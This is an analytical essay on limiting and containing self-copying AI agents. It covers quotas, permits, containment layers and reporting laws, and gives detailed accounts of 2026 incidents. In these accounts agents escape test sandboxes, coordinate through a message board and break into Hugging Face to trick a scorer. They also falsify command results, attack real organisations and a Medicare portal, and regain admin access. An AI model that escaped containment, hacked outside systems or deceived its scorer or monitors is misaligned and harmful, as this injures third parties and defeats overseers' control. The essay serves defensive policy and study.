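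It is uncertain how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. British scientific advisers noted that mirror molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Russian-language news site KZ24. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep studying the question with mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria, but not to build a mirror bacterium, which might be impossible to remove afterwards.

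### Applying the limits to AI

Each of the four limits has an equivalent for AI systems and a characteristic way of failing.

| Limit | Equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build none | No agent may install a model on a new computer | The ability comes with ordinary computer skills |
| Approve each copy | A person authorises each launch | Too many requests for anyone to read |
| Cap the total | A fixed quota of computing power | Works only on computers whose owner enforces it |
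| Limit generations | Each launch permit allows one generation fewer | An agent that can alter or forge permits can reset the count |

Creating mirror bacteria would take a long, dedicated project, so stopping the project would prevent them from being made. AI systems, however, acquire the ability to copy themselves more or less by accident, because it consists of skills that customers pay for, such as moving files, installing software and fixing errors. A laboratory that refused to build anything with that ability would have to give up much of its business, but it could still forbid agents to copy themselves and withhold the permissions they would need to do so. These restrictions should do little harm to its business, because the company can use its own software to start as many instances as its customers want, just as a factory can make tools that don't copy themselves.

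Keeping a model's weights secret already does much to limit copying. An agent that relies on a commercial model resembles a machine with a broadcast architecture, because it stops working if the company cuts off access. A laboratory could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on processors to which it has given a key. A thief would then need both the file and the key, much as an escaped machine would need its artificial vitamin.

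#### Human approval

Having a person approve every launch soon becomes impractical. Anthropic has reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once. If each ran for an hour and a person needed 30 seconds to approve its replacement, keeping up would take 250 people working without a break, and they would probably stop reading the requests within a day.

A person could instead approve a whole job, for example up to 50 agents for two hours, and have software block any additional agents. Only unusual requests would then need individual approval, such as an agent asking to use a new computer, start a model from its weights or extend its own running time. These requests would be few enough for someone to consider each one properly.

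Limiting how many requests each agent can make also helps, and is easier than finding a gatekeeper who rejects almost all of them. The gatekeeper in *Reachability, Not Observation* rejected about 86% of requests but could still fail, because each agent made eight. If each agent could make only two, rejecting slightly more than half would keep the average number of launches per agent below one.

#### Quotas

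A quota on computing resources caps the number of running copies without anyone having to count them, because each copy needs memory and processing power. If a model needs eight processors and a project's quota is 80, the project can run at most ten copies, whatever its agents attempt. The software that assigns processors must enforce the quota. A written instruction is not enough, because some models disobeyed one in tests.

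The size of the cap can follow from how many escaped copies a laboratory is prepared to risk. Suppose that in each generation one approved copy in k produces an unapproved one, and that the unapproved copies have a reproduction number R below 1. To keep the average number of unapproved copies at or below U, the laboratory can run at most

N = U × k × (1 − R)

approved copies. If k is 10,000 and R is 0.9, a laboratory willing to accept an average of one unapproved copy could run 1,000 approved ones. If better monitoring reduced R to 0.5, it could run 5,000. Nobody has measured k or R for a real system, so these figures can't yet justify a particular cap. But the formula does give a laboratory a reason to invest in removing escaped copies, because doing so lets it run more approved ones safely. Once R reaches 1, no cap above zero is low enough.

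Quotas limit only the computers a laboratory controls. An agent that breaks into another company's servers uses that company's processors, so the laboratory's own usage will look normal.

#### Generation limits and expiry dates

A generation limit for agents would work through permits. An agent that a person launched might hold a permit for three further generations. When it launched another agent, the company's software would issue the new one a permit for two, and an agent whose permit had run out could not launch any more. Ellery's figures show why the permit should also limit how many agents each agent may launch. With three further generations and at most five launches each, one agent could lead to a total of 156 agents, including itself (1 + 5 + 25 + 125).

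The count of copies has to be kept in software that the agents can't change. An agent with access to its own counter could reset it and keep copying itself past the limit, much as telomerase lets tumour cells keep dividing.

Failures among AI systems would also be linked, whereas the arithmetic above treats each failure as a separate accident. Software copies rarely contain random errors, because computers can check a copied file against the original, but identical copies share the same weaknesses and abilities. If one agent can find a way around the permit system, thousands of others running the same model probably can too. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a way exists and that every agent would find it. Among 2,047 agents, the expected number of failures is about 20, but there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 2,047. A long run without failures would therefore be weaker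 evidence of safety than it would be for machines that fail independently.

The termination dates in the Foresight guidelines may be more useful for AI than a limit on generations. A laboratory can issue permits that expire after a few hours unless someone renews them. When a permit expires, the agent loses access to the model and its other tools, even if nobody knows where the agent is. This shortens the time before removal, L, and reduces the number of copies. Expiring permits fail if the agent has taken the weights, because it then no longer needs the company's model.

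#### Registers and identifiers

A register of agents could also provide an equivalent of the traceability and audit trails that the guidelines demand. It could record who is responsible for each agent, which model it uses, where it runs, which agent launched it and when its permit expires. Each agent would carry an identifier, which a cloud company, bank or website could check against the register before doing business with the agent.

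An escaped copy wouldn't register itself, but without a valid entry in the register it would have trouble renting servers or opening a payment account. How much trouble depends on how many businesses check. If only one cloud company in ten turned away unregistered agents, a copy could go to the other nine. A copy could also use a stolen identifier, just as the agents in the July breach used stolen credentials, so each identifier should work only from the computers listed for it. A public register would also reveal a good deal about what companies and individuals are doing, so to protect their privacy it would probably have to let others confirm that an entry is valid without letting them read it.

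### What to count

The figure of 30,000 agents is of little use for judging danger. The agents might be short jobs that each summarise one document without internet access, or they might run for days with passwords and permission to launch others. They would do 2,500 hours of work in total if each ran for five minutes, and 720,000 if each ran for a day.

Even the number of loaded models is unclear from this figure. A server can run many agents on one loaded set of weights by processing their requests in batches. If each set served 100 agents, 30,000 agents would need only 300 sets. A rule limiting the company to 1,000 "copies" would then forbid its normal work if "copies" meant agents, but would let it more than triple that work if "copies" meant sets of weights. A company could also comply with a cap on agents by giving each agent more to do.

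A laboratory could get a better idea of the risk from several narrower counts:

- agents that can launch other agents without a person's approval, and how many each may launch
- agents that can reach both the internet and a set of weights
- the longest chain of launches since a person last approved one
- total computing power in use by agents, in processor-hours
- running instances that match no entry in the register

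The number of agents without a known owner and purpose should be zero. Even one deserves more attention than a thousand agents whose owner and purpose are known, since it may be the start of a population that nobody controls. The total computing power that agents use is harder to manipulate than a count of agents, because dividing the same work among fewer agents doesn't reduce it much. But harmless and dangerous work can use the same amount of computing power, so a laboratory would also need the counts of what agents are able to do.

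Biologists have faced a similar problem with synthetic cells, which range from simple chemical mixtures that can't reproduce to cells with a full genome. Tucholski (2026) argues that oversight should depend on a system's properties, its intended use and where people will use it, because rules for fixed categories can miss new kinds of cell. "Agent" is an equally loose category, so a limit on the number of agents would depend too much on what companies chose to call an agent.

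### Why caps fail after open release

All the limits on AI described so far work only if a person can refuse a launch, a scheduler can withhold a processor, or a company can decline to renew a permit. Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, it can't stop anyone who has downloaded them from running the model. It doesn't know how many copies are running and can't recall them. Users can delete any counter in the accompanying software and retrain the model to remove its refusals, just as a biologist could remove a mirror bacterium's dependence on laboratory nutrients.

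Nobody can set a safe limit on the number of copies of an open model and enforce it worldwide. If 10,000 people download the model and all but one respect the limit, that one person can still start a growing population of copies. Cloud companies can set quotas for their own customers, and the supply of suitable computers restricts the total.

Even so, there is a good case for open release. Outsiders can study models they can download, and much of the independent evidence on self-copying comes from open-weight models. Hospitals and government offices that can't send confidential data to an outside company can run an open model on their own machines. Open release also prevents a few companies from deciding who may use a powerful technology.

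People who build defences need to work with what they are defending against, so Freitas and Merkle's argument about nanotechnology also applies here. Jacobstein added that overly strict rules put law-abiding countries at a disadvantage and may drive research underground. Withholding a model also achieves little if an equally capable one is already public. For example, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself to a poorly defended computer.

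Laboratories could meet some of these needs without publishing weights by giving selected researchers and security teams supervised access to a model, although researchers would then depend on the goodwill of the company they were investigating. The argument that an equally capable model is already available is sound for any single release, but it doesn't justify releasing the first model that can do something new.

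This suggests treating models differently based on what they can do. For a model that can copy itself only onto poorly defended machines, the benefits of release probably outweigh the added risk, especially when similar models are already public. A model that can break into well-defended computers and keep copies running there is closer to a mirror bacterium, because its developers couldn't undo a mistake. They should have to show that release is safe before they publish the weights. They should test a version retrained not to refuse requests, since someone will make one soon after release.

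Holding back weights may only delay the problem, because other developers will eventually build comparable models. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. He thinks that in the long run, controlling the models matters less than controlling what is needed to cause harm with them. For self-copying systems, that would mainly mean controlling access to computers, money and passwords. A delay would be most useful if computer owners used it to patch their machines and learn to spot unfamiliar models running on them.

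## Keeping machines inside the laboratory

A quota or an expiring permit works only on computers that the laboratory controls, so limits on copying depend on keeping the machine there. No single barrier does this reliably, so laboratories need several, and they need to avoid mistakes that open all of them at once. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments that should have been closed, and each company published an account of what went wrong.

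### What each layer stops

Containment for an AI system has six main layers. Each of them stops something different and costs something in useful work.

| Layer | What it stops | What can still happen | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | All network traffic with the outside | People carry data or software across | No online service; staff must check and bring in all software |
| Restricted network access | Contact with any destination that staff haven't approved | An agent takes over an approved destination and goes out through it | Tasks that need other sites fail |
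| Least privilege | Use of passwords and tools that a task doesn't need | A software flaw gives the agent extra permissions | Staff must work out what each task needs, and tasks stall if they allow too little |
| Protected weights | Copying of the laboratory's own model | An agent installs an open-weight model instead | Slower access for researchers |
| Monitoring | Nothing by itself, but it warns people | Nobody acts on the warning | Computing power, and staff on call |
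| Tested shutdown | Every copy on the laboratory's own computers | Copies elsewhere keep running | Interrupted experiments, sometimes because of false alarms |

*Least privilege* means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists it first among ten principles for managing AI agents. Another is interruptibility, which means people can stop an agent while it is working.

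The first four layers only block routes out, so a laboratory that put all its resources into them would have no way to deal with a copy that escaped.

A large model's size makes its weights easier to guard. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model in Anthropic's worm experiments, takes up more than a terabyte. If a laboratory allowed only one gigabyte a day to leave the computers holding such a model, copying it out would take more than two and a half years. An ordinary test produces far less than a gigabyte of text a day, though a busy commercial service would need a higher limit.

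An air gap would end an online service, but a laboratory testing whether a model can hack has less need of the live internet. The agents in such a test mostly need ordinary software packages, which staff can bring in beforehand. The test would be less realistic, however, since a model may behave differently when it can reach real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk.

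### What "high-assurance" asks for

The scientists who signed the October 2026 letter want laboratories to adopt "high-assurance containment systems" for models that can hack. In computer security, "high assurance" means that a barrier's designers have strong evidence, such as a mathematical proof or hostile testing by outsiders, that it will hold against a skilled attacker.

An air gap is a sensible default because it needs less of this evidence than other barriers. Anyone can check that a cable is missing, but it is nearly impossible to check that a million lines of network software contain no flaw. High-assurance containment therefore means an air gap for now. It may later include connected systems, if the international body the signatories want can set standards for them.

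The term "air gap" is loose enough to allow some evasion. dpa-AFX describes it as isolating a computer "physically or logically", and logical isolation means that software blocks a physical connection. OpenAI's test environments had no direct internet access before the July breach, so on a loose reading they already nearly had a logical air gap. Only physical separation gives the assurance sought in the letter when a model can find new flaws in software.

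Some researchers are trying to make connected systems safer. *Guillotine* (2025) proposes a new kind of *hypervisor*, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones and keeps them apart. It would isolate a running model, as a supplement to training it to behave well. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* estimates that making computer security strong enough to contain AI systems reliably will probably take years, while the systems' abilities are advancing much faster. If so, laboratories would have to keep their most capable hacking models behind air gaps for years, and every competitor that connected its models sooner would make that harder.

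### Why the barriers must fail separately

Biologists have given similar advice about *gene drives*. An animal passes an ordinary gene to about half its offspring but a gene drive to nearly all of them, so a few escaped animals can spread it through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives to stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria. In 2015, 26 researchers, including prominent genetic engineers and fruit fly geneticists, agreed on precautions against accidental release, and the Lifeboat Foundation notes that they were unanimous.

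*Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory* (Akbari and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) recommended combining several strict forms of confinement. Researchers can use a physical barrier, such as a sealed room, or work where the animal couldn't survive or find a mate outdoors, for example by keeping tropical mosquitoes in a cold country. They can also use a laboratory strain that can't breed with wild animals, or split the gene drive into two parts, neither of which spreads alone. These protections fail for different reasons, so if someone leaves a door open, the climate outside is still too cold for the mosquitoes.

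The closest equivalent in AI to splitting the drive is to encrypt a model's weights and keep the key on another machine.

Arithmetic shows how much the different reasons matter. Suppose that a laboratory has three barriers and that each fails once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same run with probability

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 0.1%. Now suppose that the barriers also have a fault in common, such as an administrator's password that opens all of them, and that this fault occurs once in 1,000 runs. It is a thousand times as likely as three separate failures, so it accounts for nearly all the risk. The chance of at least one escape over 1,000 runs becomes

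1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%

A fourth barrier with the same weakness would leave the chance of an escape over 1,000 runs at 63%. Halving the rate of the shared fault would lower it to 39%. To lower it to 1%, the laboratory would have to make the shared fault about a hundred times rarer, or roughly once in 100,000 runs. Money spent on finding what the barriers have in common will therefore usually reduce the risk more than money spent on another barrier.

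AI agents also make failures less independent, because they look for faults and can tell one another what they find. Suppose that each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 1,200 agents, about the number that took part in the events before the Hugging Face breach, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds it. One or two escape if the agents can't communicate, but all 1,200 may escape if they can leave each other notes. Preventing agents from communicating is therefore as important as keeping them off the internet.

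### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July breach began during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers' models because it wanted to find the limit of its models' abilities. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and reached the internet through it.

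The same service let agents communicate. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using this message board and forbidden internet access around that time.

OpenAI had two more chances to stop the agents before they attacked anyone outside. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it failed. This time responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders removed passwords and blocked the flaws they knew about, and OpenAI resumed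 the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, investigated their behaviour, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board from 7 to 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they most often explained the attack as a way to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Most had already got the answers by cheating, according to OpenAI, but thought the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

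dpa-AFX wrote that the AI had "schemed to conceal its actions". METR and Redwood give a narrower picture. In more than 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had made a command appear to give a false result. All the cases they saw were simple trials that were easy to notice. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Even so, agents that can falsify records for a scorer could do the same to a monitor, so a laboratory should keep its monitoring records where agents can't write to them.

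Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. An alarm at OpenAI on 19 July led to a new investigation, and on 20 July the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials.

Four of the six layers had failed to some extent. The network restrictions had a gap at the shared service. Many sandboxes used the same password for that service, which violated least privilege. OpenAI had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble (*chain-of-thought monitoring*), but it wasn't running them on these tests. When other alarms went off, people let the agents continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly emphasizes these missed warnings, because the first alarm came two weeks before the attack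 on Hugging Face.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their ability to detect it is weak evidence that they would detect the next one. An earlier alert would also not have helped if the staff had again decided to let the run continue.

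OpenAI now expects the people on call to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alarm on 27 June was genuine, so this rule would have required them to pause the run if OpenAI had classed the alarm as severe. The company aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause should come within about an hour of detection. In July, a pause that soon could have interrupted the agents before they developed a general method of cheating, which took them about four hours. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

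The other changes deal with the barriers themselves. Risky code must now run in stronger sandboxes with two separate sets of network controls, one on the sandbox and one on the surrounding group of computers. These controls fit the gene-drive researchers' advice only if the two sets don't depend on the same passwords or service. OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. The company says the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

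No outsider has published an assessment of whether the changes work. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, not the safeguards or the planned fixes. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six runs, in three incidents, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. In each case, Anthropic had asked the model to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional target, and had told it that it had no internet access. In fact, the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

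In the most serious incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the registry's security removed it. The third model, which Anthropic hasn't released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

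The network restriction was the missing layer. Nobody had checked that it was in place, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The earliest incidents date from April and Anthropic found all three on 24 July, so at least one went unnoticed for 12 weeks or more, far longer than the ten days companies typically take to detect an intruder. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

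Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Because the connection was open by mistake, this figure measures how rarely the models went through it and attacked someone, not how well a working barrier would have held. The fault also persisted from run to run. The arithmetic above treats a shared fault as occurring at random once in 1,000 runs, but a wrong setting affects every run until someone corrects it.

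The models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned at first that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

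Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the review. It has promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and to vet the companies that supply its test environments more strictly. It was also arranging for METR to review the incidents. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training.

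Anthropic describes the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to one of alignment, meaning the models' training to act as people intend. Yann LeCun views the incidents of 2026 as mainly engineering failures. These three support his view better than the Hugging Face breach does, because the models used only basic techniques and reached the internet through a connection that someone could have closed. A physical air gap would have prevented all three, as would a simple check that the environment couldn't reach the internet.

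Meta and Google have also reported cases of autonomous hacking. These cases suggest that the problem extends beyond two companies, but dpa-AFX mentions them only in passing and doesn't explain what caused them or which layer failed.

### Stronger barriers or better-behaved models

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. On this view, laboratories also have to train models not to try to get out.

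OpenAI's results give some support to this. After the breach, the company measured how often a model in the ExploitGym tests tried to break into systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers' models have. These were the company's own preliminary experiments, but even a much smaller reduction would be worth having.

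Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These 198 tasks, some of which may be impossible, made up 22% of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym but 93% of those discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding an agent for reporting that it is stuck, would take away much of the motive for cheating with few drawbacks. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely in such cases.

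However, a model's good behaviour is a poor substitute for a barrier. Some OpenAI agents refused to join the attack, and one wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but it went on to treat a go-ahead on the board as authorisation, although the message came from another agent. Approvals should therefore reach an agent only through a channel that no agent can write to. Training can also fail in the same way in every copy of a model, so it can't count as a separate barrier for each copy.

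Tests of dangerous abilities need stronger barriers than products do, because a laboratory that wants to measure the most a model can do has to remove the safeguards that make it refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both removed these safeguards, but their tests had weaker barriers than their products. Both companies could have kept monitoring in place, because a program that only watches the model and alerts people doesn't lower the model's score.

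I think the two approaches belong together, but not on equal terms.

Laboratories testing a model for dangerous abilities should rely first on barriers, such as keeping the computer off the internet. Engineers can check such a barrier before the test, but nobody can yet predict with similar confidence how a model will behave on an unfamiliar task.

### Preparing for an escape

OpenAI took ten days to find every running version of the models, even though it had started them itself on machines it controlled. It began stopping the tests on 19 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work using the family of models responsible and had locked down the weights, but on 29 July they found another version from the same family still running. In ten days, a population of escaped copies that doubled every three days would have grown about tenfold.

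A laboratory can find out how long removal takes by rehearsing it. One team could start a harmless program in an obscure part of the company's systems, with a few copies elsewhere, and time how long another team takes to find and stop them all. If copies double every three days, the limit for removing them is about 4.3 days, so a team that takes ten days in a drill has to get faster. A real search would probably take longer, because the copies might hide.

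The drill should also cover what copies leave behind. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found keys and tools that earlier agents had stored in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting every running copy would not have prevented that, so responders also have to replace passwords and keys, and rebuild any system the agents controlled. OpenAI did both in July, disabling 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removing 22 administrator accounts they had created.

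#### Help from other companies

Once agents leave the laboratory, only the owners of other computers can remove them. OpenAI's agents used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, as a base for attacking Hugging Face, and kept stolen credentials in an account at another company, so several firms had to share what they knew to clean up. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI called, and the companies compared records and recognised that they were dealing with the same intruders.

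Laboratories could arrange this help in advance. Each could keep a list of people at the large cloud and network companies who could suspend an account or cut off a server at any hour. The laboratories and companies would also need to agree on what evidence justifies doing so, because a false alarm could take an innocent customer's business offline.

Defenders may need AI systems too, and these can be unavailable when they are needed most. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, according to Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data*. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, the same open-weight model that had directed the spread between devices in Anthropic's experiment. This supports open release, though companies could also solve the problem by approving trusted defenders before an emergency.

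In August 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, CrowdStrike and others made a similar request in a letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that the signatories think AI laboratories should give their best models to organisations such as hospitals, so that these can prepare. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* adds that they want defenders to have the most capable models during major incidents, along with funding, training and practical support. A model that is good at defence is usually also good at attack, so any organisation that receives one would need to guard it.

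#### Household devices

Televisions, routers and cameras are harder to protect than a company's servers because nobody manages them from day to day. Quarantining infected home networks worked well against the Mirai botnet, but securing devices beforehand would leave fewer infections to clean up.

The reproduction number gives a rough target. If escaped copies try devices at random and each would otherwise produce R new copies, then securing a share s of the vulnerable devices lowers the number to R × (1 − s). Growth stops when

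s > 1 − 1/R

Securing half the devices is enough if R is 2, but an R of 5 requires securing 80%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how many people to vaccinate. The share would need to be higher for an agent that seeks out the remaining weak devices.

Few people update a television by hand, so manufacturers could get much closer to these shares by installing security updates automatically and giving every device its own password. The cheapest devices are the hardest to secure because their makers may offer no updates. In that case, internet providers could block the connections the devices don't need.

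#### If removal fails

RAND has also studied what governments could do about an AI system that had already spread around the world. It considered shutting down parts of the internet, disabling electronics with the pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, and using other AI systems to hunt the rogue one. A shutdown or a pulse would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to respond. Specialised AI systems might do less damage, but someone would have to build them before the emergency and make sure they could be stopped afterwards.

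## Reporting risks and incidents

Other companies can help remove an escaped copy only if someone tells them about it. First, someone has to notice that a machine has done something it shouldn't have. The laboratory then has to decide how serious the incident is, and tell a regulator and the owners of the affected computers. Other laboratories need enough detail to fix the same weakness in their own systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and documents the government later released show delays at almost every step.

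### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it turned to a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The dates are in eastern Australian time, and it was still 18 June in California when the agent got in.

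| Event | Date | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks in | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has a written record of the incident | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | About 19 September | 92 |
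| OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney | 6 October | 109 |

OpenAI explained in its email that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The model didn't copy itself, but installing a copy would have required the same kind of access.

Nobody noticed the break-in at Services Australia for weeks. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of old runs after the breach at Hugging Face, which, unlike the agency, had detected its own intruders. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

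OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. This is a poor reason to wait, because the owner of a server is usually better placed to establish what happened on it, and can fix the vulnerability in the meantime. Kwon conceded that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

The warning arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but staff checked that inbox only once a day and took almost 36 hours to see the message. The warning took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A laboratory could avoid much of this delay by phoning a named contact, and a government could help by publishing one number for all such calls.

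Early reports can also be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, a Vietnamese article that relies on other outlets, lists authentication data among the files retrieved. If that is correct, OpenAI's first account was incomplete. A reporting system should therefore allow for corrections and not penalise laboratories that make them promptly.

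OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Its search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing tests from as early as November 2025 and has promised to immediately notify those affected. OpenAI also supports compulsory reporting, which the Australian government is considering.

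### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have reporting rules for AI developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for *high-risk systems*, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and for general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*, a category that includes the most capable models. Developers of these general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

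| Rule | What counts | First report due | Who receives it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Yearly anonymous summary from 2027 |
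| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Closely follows California's list | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority | No general duty |
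| AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | The same kinds of serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty |
| Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty |

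SB 53 covers *frontier models*, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The difference between the deadlines matters more for machines that copy themselves than for most dangers. If escaped copies doubled every three days from the moment of discovery, one copy would become two by New York's three-day deadline, about three by the Code's five-day deadline and 32 by California's 15-day deadline. California's 24-hour rule would help only if the developer already thought that someone was about to be hurt.

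All these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. If a 72-hour rule in Australia had applied to OpenAI, and it had discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, it would have had to report by 15 August, 57 days after the break-in. Under a 15-day rule, it could have waited until 69 days after the break-in. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a monitoring duty. Otherwise, a laboratory that monitors its agents less closely will have less to report.

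None of these rules requires a developer to notify the owner when its agent enters someone else's computer. Other laws, such as those on leaks of personal data, might require this, but the Medicare breach apparently exposed no personal data. A report to officials in Sacramento or Brussels would have done little to help Services Australia unless those officials had passed it on.

### An escape that hurts nobody

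Suppose that during an internal test at a large American laboratory, an agent copies its own weights to an outside server and starts running there. Staff find the copy and delete it after two days. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is trivial. The laboratory offers the model in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice.

Only the Code would clearly require a report. It lists the self-exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so the laboratory would have five days from learning of its model's involvement to send a first report to the AI Office. A final report would be due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The laboratory might dispute whether the breach was serious, or whether the Code covers a model it never meant to release in Europe.

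The AI Act alone probably wouldn't require a report. It defines a serious incident by harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and this event caused no serious harm to any of them. Article 73 would also apply only if the agent was a high-risk system.

California wouldn't require a report either. Under SB 53, a laboratory must report the theft or escape of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if it results in death or injury. A report could be required if the agent had falsified its records to hide the copy from staff, but only if the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk and hadn't occurred in a test designed to provoke it. The laboratory would be the first to judge whether those two conditions were met.

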